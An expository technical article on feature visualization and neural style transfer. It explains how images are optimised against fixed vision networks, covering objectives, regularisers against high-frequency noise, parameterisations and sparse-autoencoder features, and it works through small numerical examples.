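# Feature Visualization and Neural Style Transfer as Methods of Optimising Images

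## The shared method of changing an image while the network stays fixed

Feature visualization and neural style transfer both make pictures with a neural network that was trained only to recognise them. In both, a program keeps the trained network fixed and changes the input image a little at a time until the numbers inside the network reach some goal. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, produces an image that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible, and researchers use it to find out what that part detects. Neural style transfer combines the objects and layout of one picture, typically a photograph, with the colours and textures of another, typically a painting.

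Feature visualization and neural style transfer have different purposes but use nearly the same procedure. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, groups them together because both make use of a vision network's rich internal description of an image. Both methods use that description to specify the properties an image should have, then adjust the image until it has them.

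### What the network computes

Both methods were developed using convolutional networks, which take in an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and process it in layers. Convolutional layers apply filters, which are small blocks of weights. To apply a filter to one patch of the image, the network multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Most networks then set any negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU (for rectified linear unit). The final number is an activation, the output of one unit for this image.

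The same filter then moves across the rest of the image, one position at a time, and its activations form a grid called a feature map. A filter applied in this way is called a channel. A layer has many channels, and the next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of feature maps.

Style transfer usually uses VGG-19, a network that Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). It has about 144 million weights, arranged in 16 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, in which every unit draws on every activation of the layer below. The last layer outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in a contest that uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The input is 224 pixels square and the first layer has 64 channels, so a single photograph yields about 3.2 million activations in that layer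 alone. Five pooling layers keep only the largest number in each 2×2 block. The feature maps therefore shrink from 224 positions on a side to 14 in the last convolutional layers, while the number of channels grows to 512.

Every filter in VGG-19 covers only 3×3 positions, but units in later layers depend on much larger areas of the image. A unit depends on 5×5 pixels after two layers and 7×7 after three. For the 16-layer version of the network, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) gives 196 pixels as the width of this area for the last convolutional layer. According to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, the first layers detect edges and simple textures, later ones detect more complex patterns, and the last convolutional layers detect objects or parts of objects.

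### Gradients that reach the pixels

Training sets the network's weights. A batch of training images goes through the network, a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then takes the next batch. Simonyan and Zisserman ran 370,000 of these steps with 256 images per batch, which took two to three weeks on four graphics processors.

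Backpropagation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time using the chain rule. It can continue past the first layer's weights to the input, because the pixels enter the same sums as those weights, and this gives the output's rate of change with respect to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes its method as similar to training, except that the weights stay fixed at their final values and the image changes.

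They also wrote out what each kind of layer does to the gradient on its way down:

- A convolutional layer spreads each incoming value back over the patch it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
- A ReLU passes the gradient wherever its own input was positive and blocks it everywhere else.
- A max-pooling layer sends the whole gradient to the one position in the block that held the largest number.

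At the bottom there is one number per pixel and colour.

These numbers hold only close to the current image. Simonyan and colleagues treat the network's score near a given image as a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. If the image changes enough, some ReLUs switch on or off, or a different position becomes the largest in its block, and the weights are no longer correct. So the program takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and takes another.

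### The template

With the pixel gradient in hand, the whole procedure comes down to a loop:

1. Choose a set of numbers z, the parameters.
2. Turn z into an image x.
3. Run x through the fixed network and record the activations of interest.
4. Compute the objective from those activations, and add a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image from filling with meaningless patterns.
5. Backpropagate the total to z and change z by a small step.
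6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the objective no longer improves or after a set number of steps.

The program minimises L(Φ(x)) + λR(x) over the parameters z, where x = g(z) is the image. The function g turns the parameters into pixels, Φ(x) is the recorded activations, L is the objective, R is the regulariser and λ is the weight of R. To maximise an activation, one sets L to the negative of that activation.

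In the simplest case, z is the list of pixel values and g leaves them unchanged. But z can also be a set of Fourier coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of waves, or the input code of a separate image-generating network. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* allows any differentiable g, since the chain rule can then carry the gradient from pixels to parameters. The search could usually settle on many different images, and the parameterisation affects which one it reaches.

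Most of the variety in the field comes from swapping L. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2015 paper covers three kinds of picture with a single formula:

- If L is the squared distance between the activations of x and those of a reference photograph, the result is a reconstruction of the photograph from its activations. They call this inversion.
- If L is minus the activation of one unit, the result is activation maximization.
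- If L is minus a weighted sum of activations, and the weights are the positive activations of a reference photograph, the result exaggerates whatever the network already detects in that photograph.

They add that style transfer fits the same formula, as inversion with an extra term for the painting. They used essentially the same parameters in all their experiments. They ran about 300 steps per image, which on an ordinary processor took a few seconds for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones. This is very little computing time compared with training.

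### A worked example with four pixels

A single unit with four input pixels gives an example that can be worked by hand. Its weights are (1, −1, 2, 0), and it has no bias or ReLU. If every pixel starts at 0.5, the activation is 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.0 + 0 = 1.0. The activation is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its derivative with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight. The gradient is (1, −1, 2, 0) for any image.

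Suppose first that the aim is to maximise the activation. One step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of the gradient to the pixels, which become (0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.5), and the activation rises to 1.6. Every later step uses the same gradient and raises the activation by another 0.6.

Suppose now that the target activation is 2 and the loss is ½(activation − 2)². The derivative of this loss with respect to the activation is the error, activation − 2, so the gradient on the pixels is the weights multiplied by the error. The error starts at −1, and the first gradient descent step gives the same four pixels as before and an activation of 1.6. The error is then −0.4, so the second step is 0.4 times as long and brings the activation to 1.84. Each step closes 60% of the remaining gap.

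| Step | Activation when maximising | Activation when matching a target of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.936 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.974 |

Matching an activation to a target changes the image less as the activation nears the target, and stops when it gets there. Maximising an activation has no such stopping point, though in a deep network its gradient does change from step to step. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) applies the matching loss to the photograph in style transfer, summed over every activation in a layer.

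A maximised image therefore needs a limit from outside the unit, and the choice of limit affects the picture. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) fixes the image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. If the norm in the example stays at its starting value of 1, the best image is a rescaled copy of the weights, about (0.41, −0.41, 0.82, 0), with an activation of 2.45. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtract λ times the sum of the squared pixels from the score. With λ = 1, the image settles at (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0), where the activation is 3. (Pixels can be negative here because programs usually subtract an average colour from the image first.) A third option is to confine every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The best image is then (1, 0, 1, anything), and its activation is also 3.

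Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that a bound is most needed in networks without normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Without these layers, increasing an image's contrast also increases the activations, so the search can score well without finding any particular pattern.

The fourth pixel has a weight of zero, so it affects neither objective and keeps its starting value unless a regulariser changes it. Matching constrains the image even less, since any image is a perfect solution if its first pixel, minus the second, plus twice the third equals 2. Which solution the program finds depends on where it starts. Real networks also leave images undetermined in this way, on a much larger scale.

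### How the method developed

Mahendran and Vedaldi trace very similar searches back to early neural networks, before deep learning. Erhan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in 2009 and coined the term "activation maximization". They used tiny images, 28×28 handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of natural scenes. They started from random pixels, followed the gradient, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the dataset. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly ended in roughly the same pattern, even though the activation of a third-layer unit could in principle have many separate peaks.

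In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and maximised the scores in its output layer, one category at a time. They started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. Their pictures tend to show several aspects of a category at once.

A year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, matched activations instead of maximising them. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced in some layer, then started from noise and searched for an image that produced the same ones. The reconstruction shows what information the layer has kept. Several layers kept photographically accurate detail. They could still recover recognisable images from the 1,000 numbers near the output, but five runs gave five different images that all produced practically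 the same numbers. This is the slack of the four-pixel example, and here it is informative because the differences between the images show what the network has discarded.

Both branches reached a wide public in 2015. On 18 June, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described in the Google blog post *Inceptionism* how they fed a photograph into a network, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, each pass made it more like a bird, which strengthened the bird-related activations on the next, until a detailed bird appeared. They released the code two weeks later as *DeepDream* (2015). In August, Gatys and colleagues published neural style transfer. They started from a noise image and adjusted it to match a photograph's activations in one layer of VGG-19 and a painting's correlations between channels in five layers.

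Work on feature visualization in these years focused largely on regularisers, because maximisation alone tends to produce noise that has much in common with adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network responds strongly and wrongly. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) brought the objectives and regularisers together and presented images for every channel of GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet, introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), has 22 layers with weights, most of them in modules that apply 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel and stack the resulting feature maps.

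*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector. Every patch can exchange information with every other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter reaches only its neighbours. The vision transformer is differentiable throughout, so the loop above runs on it unchanged.

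CLIP is a family of models that map images and text to comparable vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that each batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of an image and a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of the N true pairs and lowers that of the rest. The similarity between an image and a sentence is a single number with a gradient with respect to the pixels, so it can serve as the objective in place of an activation.

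## Choosing what to maximise in feature visualization

A feature visualization shows whatever its objective measures, so the first decision is which number to maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices, from a single unit in a middle layer to the network's final output. It also discusses combinations of units. In the table, a[x, y, z] is the activation at position (x, y) in channel z of some layer, S_k is the network's score for class k, P_k is the probability it assigns to that class, and v is a list of weights, one per channel.

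| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | a[x, y, z] | One pattern, in the part of the image that the neuron depends on |
| A channel | Sum of a[x, y, z] over all positions | The same kind of pattern, repeated across the image |
| A layer (DeepDream) | Sum of a[x, y, z]² over all positions and channels | An exaggeration of whatever the layer already detects in the starting image |
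| A class score | S_k | Evidence for the class |
| A class probability | P_k | Evidence for the class, or against the other classes |
| A direction | Sum of v_z · a[x, y, z] over channels, at one position or all of them | A pattern that drives a combination of channels |

A neuron here is a single unit. Researchers often also call a whole channel a neuron, because all of its units share one filter. The numbered GoogLeNet neurons below, for example, are whole channels.

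### Neurons, channels and layers

A neuron depends on a limited patch of the image, so the gradient of its objective is zero for every pixel outside that patch. Inside the patch, some pixels matter much more than others, and *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* points out that the finished picture doesn't show which. The channel objective avoids this problem because every pixel lies near the centre of several units' patches. The whole image therefore fills with copies of the pattern that activates the channel most strongly. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective.

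The layer objective sums the squares of all the activations in a layer. The derivative of a² is 2a, so a unit with an activation of 4 affects the gradient twice as much as one with an activation of 2, and a unit at zero has no effect. The objective therefore strengthens whatever the starting image already activates, which is how DeepDream could turn a cloud into a bird. Mahendran and Vedaldi's weighted sum works similarly, but its weights come from the original photograph and stay fixed, while the layer objective weights each unit by its current activation, which changes at every step.

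### Scores and probabilities

A class score, also called a logit, can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

To produce a picture of a class, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class's score rather than its probability P_k, because an image can raise P_k just by lowering the scores of the other classes. They also tried maximising the probability and found the results "not visually prominent".

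Suppose a network has 1,000 classes and some image gives all of them a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.1%. If the program changes the image so that the goose score stays at 0 and the other 999 scores fall to −10, the probability of "goose" rises to about 96%. Raising the goose score to 10 and leaving the others at 0 gives the same probability, but only this second image needs to contain anything like a goose.

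*Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from logits, but it offers a competing explanation, which is that the softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. The derivative of P_k with respect to S_k is P_k(1 − P_k). In the example this is about 0.001 at the start, and it approaches zero again as P_k approaches 1, so the gradient is tiny at both ends. A known remedy from work on adversarial examples is to use the LogSumExp of the scores and maximise

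log P_k = S_k − log Σ_j exp(S_j)

The derivative of log P_k with respect to S_k is 1 − P_k, which starts close to 1. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising log P_k did not seem to work better than maximising the raw probability.

That is weak evidence against tiny gradients as the whole explanation. At any image, the gradients of P_k and log P_k point in the same direction and differ only in length, and many optimisers rescale their steps anyway. Optimisation can also still raise log P_k by suppressing the other scores. In the example, the gradient of log P_k pushes the goose score up with a weight of 0.999 and the other scores down with weights that total 0.999. Suppression therefore remains a plausible cause, but the evidence is informal and inconclusive.

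The score also has a weakness, since it ignores the other classes. A picture that maximises the score of one dog breed may raise the scores of similar breeds just as much. *Feature Visualization* describes the probability as a principled target once a strong learned prior (a model of what natural images look like) constrains the picture.

### Why optimise when a dataset can be searched

A much simpler way to find out what activates a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the neuron's activation for each, and look at the photographs with the highest values. These are real images, so they need no regulariser.

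The main argument for optimisation is that it separates causes from correlates. If a neuron's top photographs all show boats on water, the neuron might respond to hulls, to water or to both. An optimised image starts from noise, and the program changes it only in ways that should raise the activation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat it as evidence that curves cause a neuron to fire if optimisation reliably produces them. But the regulariser also shapes the image, so the inference is safest for content that the regulariser would not add by itself.

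Optimisation can also answer questions that a fixed set of photographs cannot. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of how a particular picture would have to change for an additional neuron to activate.

Dataset examples show the whole range of a neuron's activation levels, while optimisation usually gives only one extremely positive example and, with the sign reversed, one extremely negative one. Olah and colleagues studied neurons in an early layer of GoogLeNet that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Photographs that activated these neurons strongly contained curves in the expected orientation, and those that activated them moderately tended to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.

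Synthetic images and dataset photographs work well as checks on each other. For unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* first produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Further images, made with an added term that rewards differences between them, included some without eyes and one with upward curves. This suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Researchers have separately studied, with human participants, how much synthetic images help people who could look at natural ones instead.

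### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Both methods assume that there is one thing to find, but this assumption can fail. When *Feature Visualization* optimised several images for unit 55 in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet and rewarded differences between them, the results showed cats, foxes and cars.

Olah and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated inputs. One such neuron responds to both cat faces and cars. Its optimised images contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars, so they reject the explanation that it detects a subtle property cat faces and cars share. A single optimised image summarises a polysemantic neuron poorly, since it may show only one of the cases or an odd mixture of them.

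Not every neuron is like this. *Curve Detectors*, another article in Distill, reports that optimising for curve neurons always produced images of curves, even when the objective included a term that rewarded variety among the images.

Olah and colleagues also traced where some of the mixing comes from. Layer mixed4c of GoogLeNet has a neuron that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. The researchers call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell the two signals apart.

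If this account is right, that layer represents cars as a pattern across many neurons, so maximising any single neuron would give a misleading picture of that pattern.

### Directions in activation space

Feature visualization can also maximise a weighted combination of activations. A layer's activations at one position form a vector a with one entry per channel. A second vector v of the same length contains the weights, which define a direction in activation space. The objective is the dot product v · a. Maximising a single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

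The dot product can grow even when the activations don't align more closely with v. Take v = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) point exactly along v and give a dot product of 5. The activations (10, 4) point in a different direction but give 9.2, because the first channel is so strong. Dividing by the length of the activation vector corrects for this, so the first pair scores 1 and the second about 0.85. When v has length 1, as it does here, this is the cosine similarity.

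Feature visualization can maximise almost any direction in activation space, and it is not obvious which directions are worth visualising. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. In the experience described in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons.

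Adding neurons together sometimes gives a sensible direction. Adding a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies the same idea to a classifier's decisions by maximising the summed activations of all the neurons it identifies as contributing to a prediction.

### Moving from one neuron to another

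Joint optimisation shows what satisfies two neurons at once. To see how one pattern gives way to the other, a program can make a series of images with the objective

(1 − t) · A(x) + t · B(x)

where A and B are the objectives for the two channels and t rises from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last. Google's summary of *Feature Visualization* shows such a series, which runs from a neuron for artistic patterns to a neuron for lizard eyes.

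The series is hard to read if the program optimises each frame separately. Every run starts from different noise and produces a different layout, so an eye in one frame appears somewhere else in the next. These changes in layout obscure the small differences caused by t.

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* deals with this by building every frame i from two sets of numbers:

P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

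The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. All the frames share P_shared, which usually has a lower resolution, and each frame has its own P_unique. The gradients from all the frames add up in P_shared, so large structures tend to appear in the same place in every frame, while P_unique lets each frame differ in detail. This makes aligned solutions easier to reach without changing the objective.

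The article illustrates this with two variables, x and y, that each minimise L(z) = (z² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. If x starts at 0.3 and y at −0.1, separate gradient descent takes x to 1 and y to −1. The variables can instead share a term s, which starts at 0, so that x = u + s and y = w + s. The slope is steeper at x than at y, so x has more influence on s. With a step size of 0.05, y becomes positive on the third step, and both variables end at 1.

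The article's final version also penalises differences between neighbouring frames. Even a well-aligned series covers only a few directions, while *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that hundreds interact in a real image.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Work from 2025 and 2026 increasingly uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. This small network has an encoder that converts a layer's activations into values for a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from those values. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will represent one thing even where individual neurons do not.

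Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the 512 numbers that ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, produces just before its final classification. To visualize feature l, he maximised

φ_l(x) − λ_L2 · ‖x‖² − λ_TV · TV(x)

Here φ_l(x) is the value of the feature for image x. The other two terms are regularisers, which penalise large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The program starts from noise. At each step it shifts, scales and rotates the image slightly at random, runs it through ResNet-18 and then the encoder, and backpropagates through both to update the pixels. For one feature, circular shapes emerged from the noise and then took on the texture of golf balls.

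Flovik's encoder is a single linear layer, so φ_l(x) is a weighted sum of the 512 activations plus a constant. The procedure is therefore the direction objective with learned weights. The golf ball is also an easy case, because the network had only ten classes, including golf balls, and most classes had a single dominant feature. Maximising the class score might have given a similar picture. Flovik found that classes shared more features in a more varied dataset of 100 classes.

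In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) used feature visualization to compare networks. They trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision transformers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. For each feature they chose, they optimised one image per network to maximise it. The results included curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above. For simpler features, DINOv2, a network trained without labels, produced much larger patterns than the other two.

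One of their features shows why it helps to look at both photographs and optimised images. In photographs, the feature was active on brown grass. The optimised images for some of the networks also contained birds, which suggested to Thasarathan and colleagues that animals affect it too. Someone who looked only at the photographs would probably have called it a grass feature.

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to biology in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*. They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of Parkinson's patients and healthy people. Some of its channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside a cell. The autoencoder's features separated the two better, and optimised images showed recognisable arrangements,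 such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. However, the setting they chose for this analysis left 72% of the variance in the network's activations unexplained, so these features describe only part of what the network computes.

The dictionary may also split a single concept into several features. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) argues that standard sparse autoencoders do this. On activations from DINOv2, a variant that accounts for spatial structure scored better on every interpretability measure used. Maximising a standard feature may therefore produce a clear image of only part of a concept.

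*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) explains features without optimising an image from noise. It combines photographs that activate a feature strongly or weakly with reconstructions made after turning the feature down or up. The reconstructions provide some causal evidence, which dataset search lacks. A model then writes a one-sentence description, which is tested on whether it predicts which of two new images activates the feature more.

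### Concept vectors

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction instead of waiting for an autoencoder to find one. The usual way is to collect images with and without the concept and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector v. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and visualized the vectors by maximising

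(f(x) · v) / ‖f(x)‖

where f(x) is the layer's activations for image x. The pictures for "car" contained pieces of road and vegetation as well as cars.

The visualizations revealed a problem that accuracy alone would not have, and a separate experiment supports them. For each concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that did not contain it but that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and used them as the positive examples to train a second classifier. Although none of these examples contained the concept, the second classifier detected it with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the original. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". When the researchers removed the shared component from the car vector, the road and vegetation became far less prominent in the visualization.

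Concept vectors can also come from text. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma 3, a language model that also accepts images. They recorded the activations for a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Starting from plain grey, they optimised an image until its activations at that layer had a high cosine similarity with the resulting vector. To check the images, they asked a different model, GPT-5, what each one showed.

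At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. But it had been told the category, and a random guess among four seasons is right a quarter of the time. When it wasn't told the category, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues note that a recognisable picture is evidence that the model represents the word and the image similarly, but an unrecognisable picture doesn't show the opposite, because the optimisation may have failed.

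## Keeping the image free of meaningless patterns

Maximising one of these objectives over raw pixels, without constraining the image, usually produces noise. *Feature Visualization* describes the results as full of fine, nonsensical patterns that the network responds to strongly, and reports that carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent them. In long runs, some of what the neuron really detects tends to become visible, but the fine patterns still dominate.

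These patterns are usually called high-frequency noise. Any image is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies make up the broad shapes, while the highest ones change from one pixel to the next. Sharp edges need high frequencies too, so it is hard to remove the noise without damaging the picture.

### Why noise can activate a network

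A search that produces noise has often still succeeded in reaching a very high activation. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied feature visualization to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. They raised one channel's activation to 14.3, from a normal range of 3 to 5, and the pictures were a jumble of fur, eyes and paws. Another channel reached 11.7, from a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5. At two of the three generation stages they examined, its pictures were noise that changed with the random seed.

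Adversarial examples depend on the same weakness. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers, which we can take to lie between 0 and 1. If the gradient of a class score has an average size of 0.01 per number and stays nearly constant as the image changes, moving every number by 0.005 in the direction of its gradient's sign raises the score by about 7.5. A person would hardly notice the change, which looks like faint noise because the signs often differ between neighbouring pixels.

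An adversarial example changes a photograph only slightly, while feature visualization lets the change grow for hundreds or thousands of steps. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that adversarial noise is very unlikely to occur in natural images, so a network trained on photographs has had little chance to learn to ignore it. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks that resist adversarial examples.

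### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the noise comes from the layout of the network. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces it to backpropagation through convolutional layers that shrink the image. Each unit passes its gradient back to the patch of pixels it covers. If the filter moves one position at a time, every pixel away from the border lies in the same number of patches. Many networks instead use a stride of 2, moving the filter two positions at a time.

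Suppose the filter is three pixels wide and has a stride of 2. Its patches cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Pixels 3, 5 and 7 each lie in two patches, but pixels 4 and 6 lie in only one. If every weight and every incoming gradient equals 1, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. In two dimensions the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so the rows of the gradient alternate between 4, 2, 4, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1, which makes a checkerboard. Some pixels get four times the gradient of others only because more patches cover them. Several such layers in a row can produce patterns at several scales.

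A filter's positions overlap evenly when its width is a multiple of the stride, as with a width of 4 and a stride of 2. A trained network's weights can still produce a pattern similar to the one that uneven overlap causes.

Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise, because only one position in each block receives a gradient. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured the frequencies in the gradients of ResNet50 and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling layer. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the architecture is at least partly responsible. The effect was much weaker when they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over the block.

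Muzellec and colleagues also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and found that it still predicted changes in the network's output almost as well as the full gradient did. This suggests that a program can discard much of the gradient's fine detail and still move the image in a useful direction.

The gradient patterns don't fully explain the noise, and *Feature Visualization* says that researchers do not fully understand why the patterns form. Odena and colleagues suggest that the patterns might make adversarial examples worse, since small changes to a few pixels could have outsized effects, but they did not test this.

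### Penalising fine detail

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi used total variation, which for a greyscale image x is

R(x) = Σ_ij [(x_i,j+1 − x_i,j)² + (x_i+1,j − x_i,j)²]^(β/2)

Each term measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours to the right and below. The exponent β controls how heavily the penalty falls on large differences. Along a single row, the penalty is the sum of the differences between neighbours, each raised to the power β. The table gives this penalty for three rows of 101 pixels.

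| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp edge from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ramp from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps | 1 | 0.1 |
| Faint noise that alternates between 0 and 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

With β = 2, a single sharp edge adds as much to the penalty as faint noise along the whole row. A penalty strong enough to remove the noise therefore also smooths the edge into a ramp. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 2 gave washed-out images.

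With β = 1, the penalty for an edge is no larger than for a ramp, and the penalty for noise is ten times as large as for either. But β = 1 causes a different problem in networks that pool or skip positions, where the objective depends mostly on certain pixels. The way to give those pixels the right values with the smallest penalty is to put a tiny spike at each one, because a spike has a short outline and therefore a small total variation. Mahendran and Vedaldi found such spikes in their reconstructions and accepted some loss of sharpness to remove them.

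Blurring the image slightly after every step has much the same effect as a penalty. It weakens high frequencies more than low ones, including those that make edges sharp. A bilateral filter does somewhat better because it averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of a similar colour, which preserves strong edges.

Any penalty also affects what the picture appears to show. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that maximising s(x) − λR(x), where s is the activation and R is the penalty, is equivalent to finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a prior that makes rough images improbable, and the smoothness of the final picture may come from this prior rather than from the neuron.

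### Random shifts, rotations and rescaling

Another remedy suppresses fine detail only if it depends on an exact position. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount and computes the gradient for the transformed image. Over many steps, this maximises the average activation across these transformations.

Averaging a filter's activation over small shifts of the image suppresses noise. For example, a filter with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 4 on an image with the same alternating pattern, but −4 if the pattern moves by one pixel. The average over the two positions is zero, so drawing the pattern does not increase it. A filter with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) has an activation of 4 on a plain bright area in both positions, so the optimisation can still produce broad shapes.

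Shifting the image also evens out the checkerboard in the gradient. The 2, 1, 2, 1 pattern stays fixed to the network while the image moves, so each pixel gets the larger share on some steps and the smaller share on others. Odena and colleagues made DeepDream images with the network at one fixed position and found severe artefacts. There were fewer when they changed the position at every step.

Stronger transformations can also change what the picture shows. For one feature in Stable Diffusion, Szokalski and Modrzejewski got only a muddy texture at first. Stronger transformations, together with a penalty that kept the average and spread of the optimised values normal, produced a clean cable-like structure. Dataset images that activated the feature also contained cables, so the transformations had probably helped the search escape an uninformative solution.

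### Why the parameterisation changes the result

A program can also reduce noise by optimising a different set of numbers, without any penalty or transformation. A two-pixel example shows how this can matter even though the objective stays the same.

If a unit has weights (3, 1) and a target activation of 10, and the image starts at (0, 0), gradient descent on the pixels always moves in the direction of the weights. It stops at (3, 1), where the activation is 9 + 1 = 10.

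The program can instead optimise two other numbers, a and b, with the pixels set to a + b/2 and a − b/2. The number a controls the overall brightness, which is the low-frequency part of this two-pixel image, and b controls the difference between the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is proportional to 3 + 1 = 4 and the gradient for b to (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Gradient descent now ends with pixel values of about 2.65 and 2.06. The activation is again 10, but the two pixels are much more alike.

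The factor of ½ on b causes the difference. If the pixels were a + b and a − b, gradient descent would end at (3, 1) again. In general, if the image is a matrix B times the parameters z, a gradient step on z moves the image along BBᵀ times the pixel gradient. This is called preconditioning. It changes the direction of each step and the speed of movement in each direction, but it does not change which images are the best solutions. Where there are many solutions, it affects which one the search reaches.

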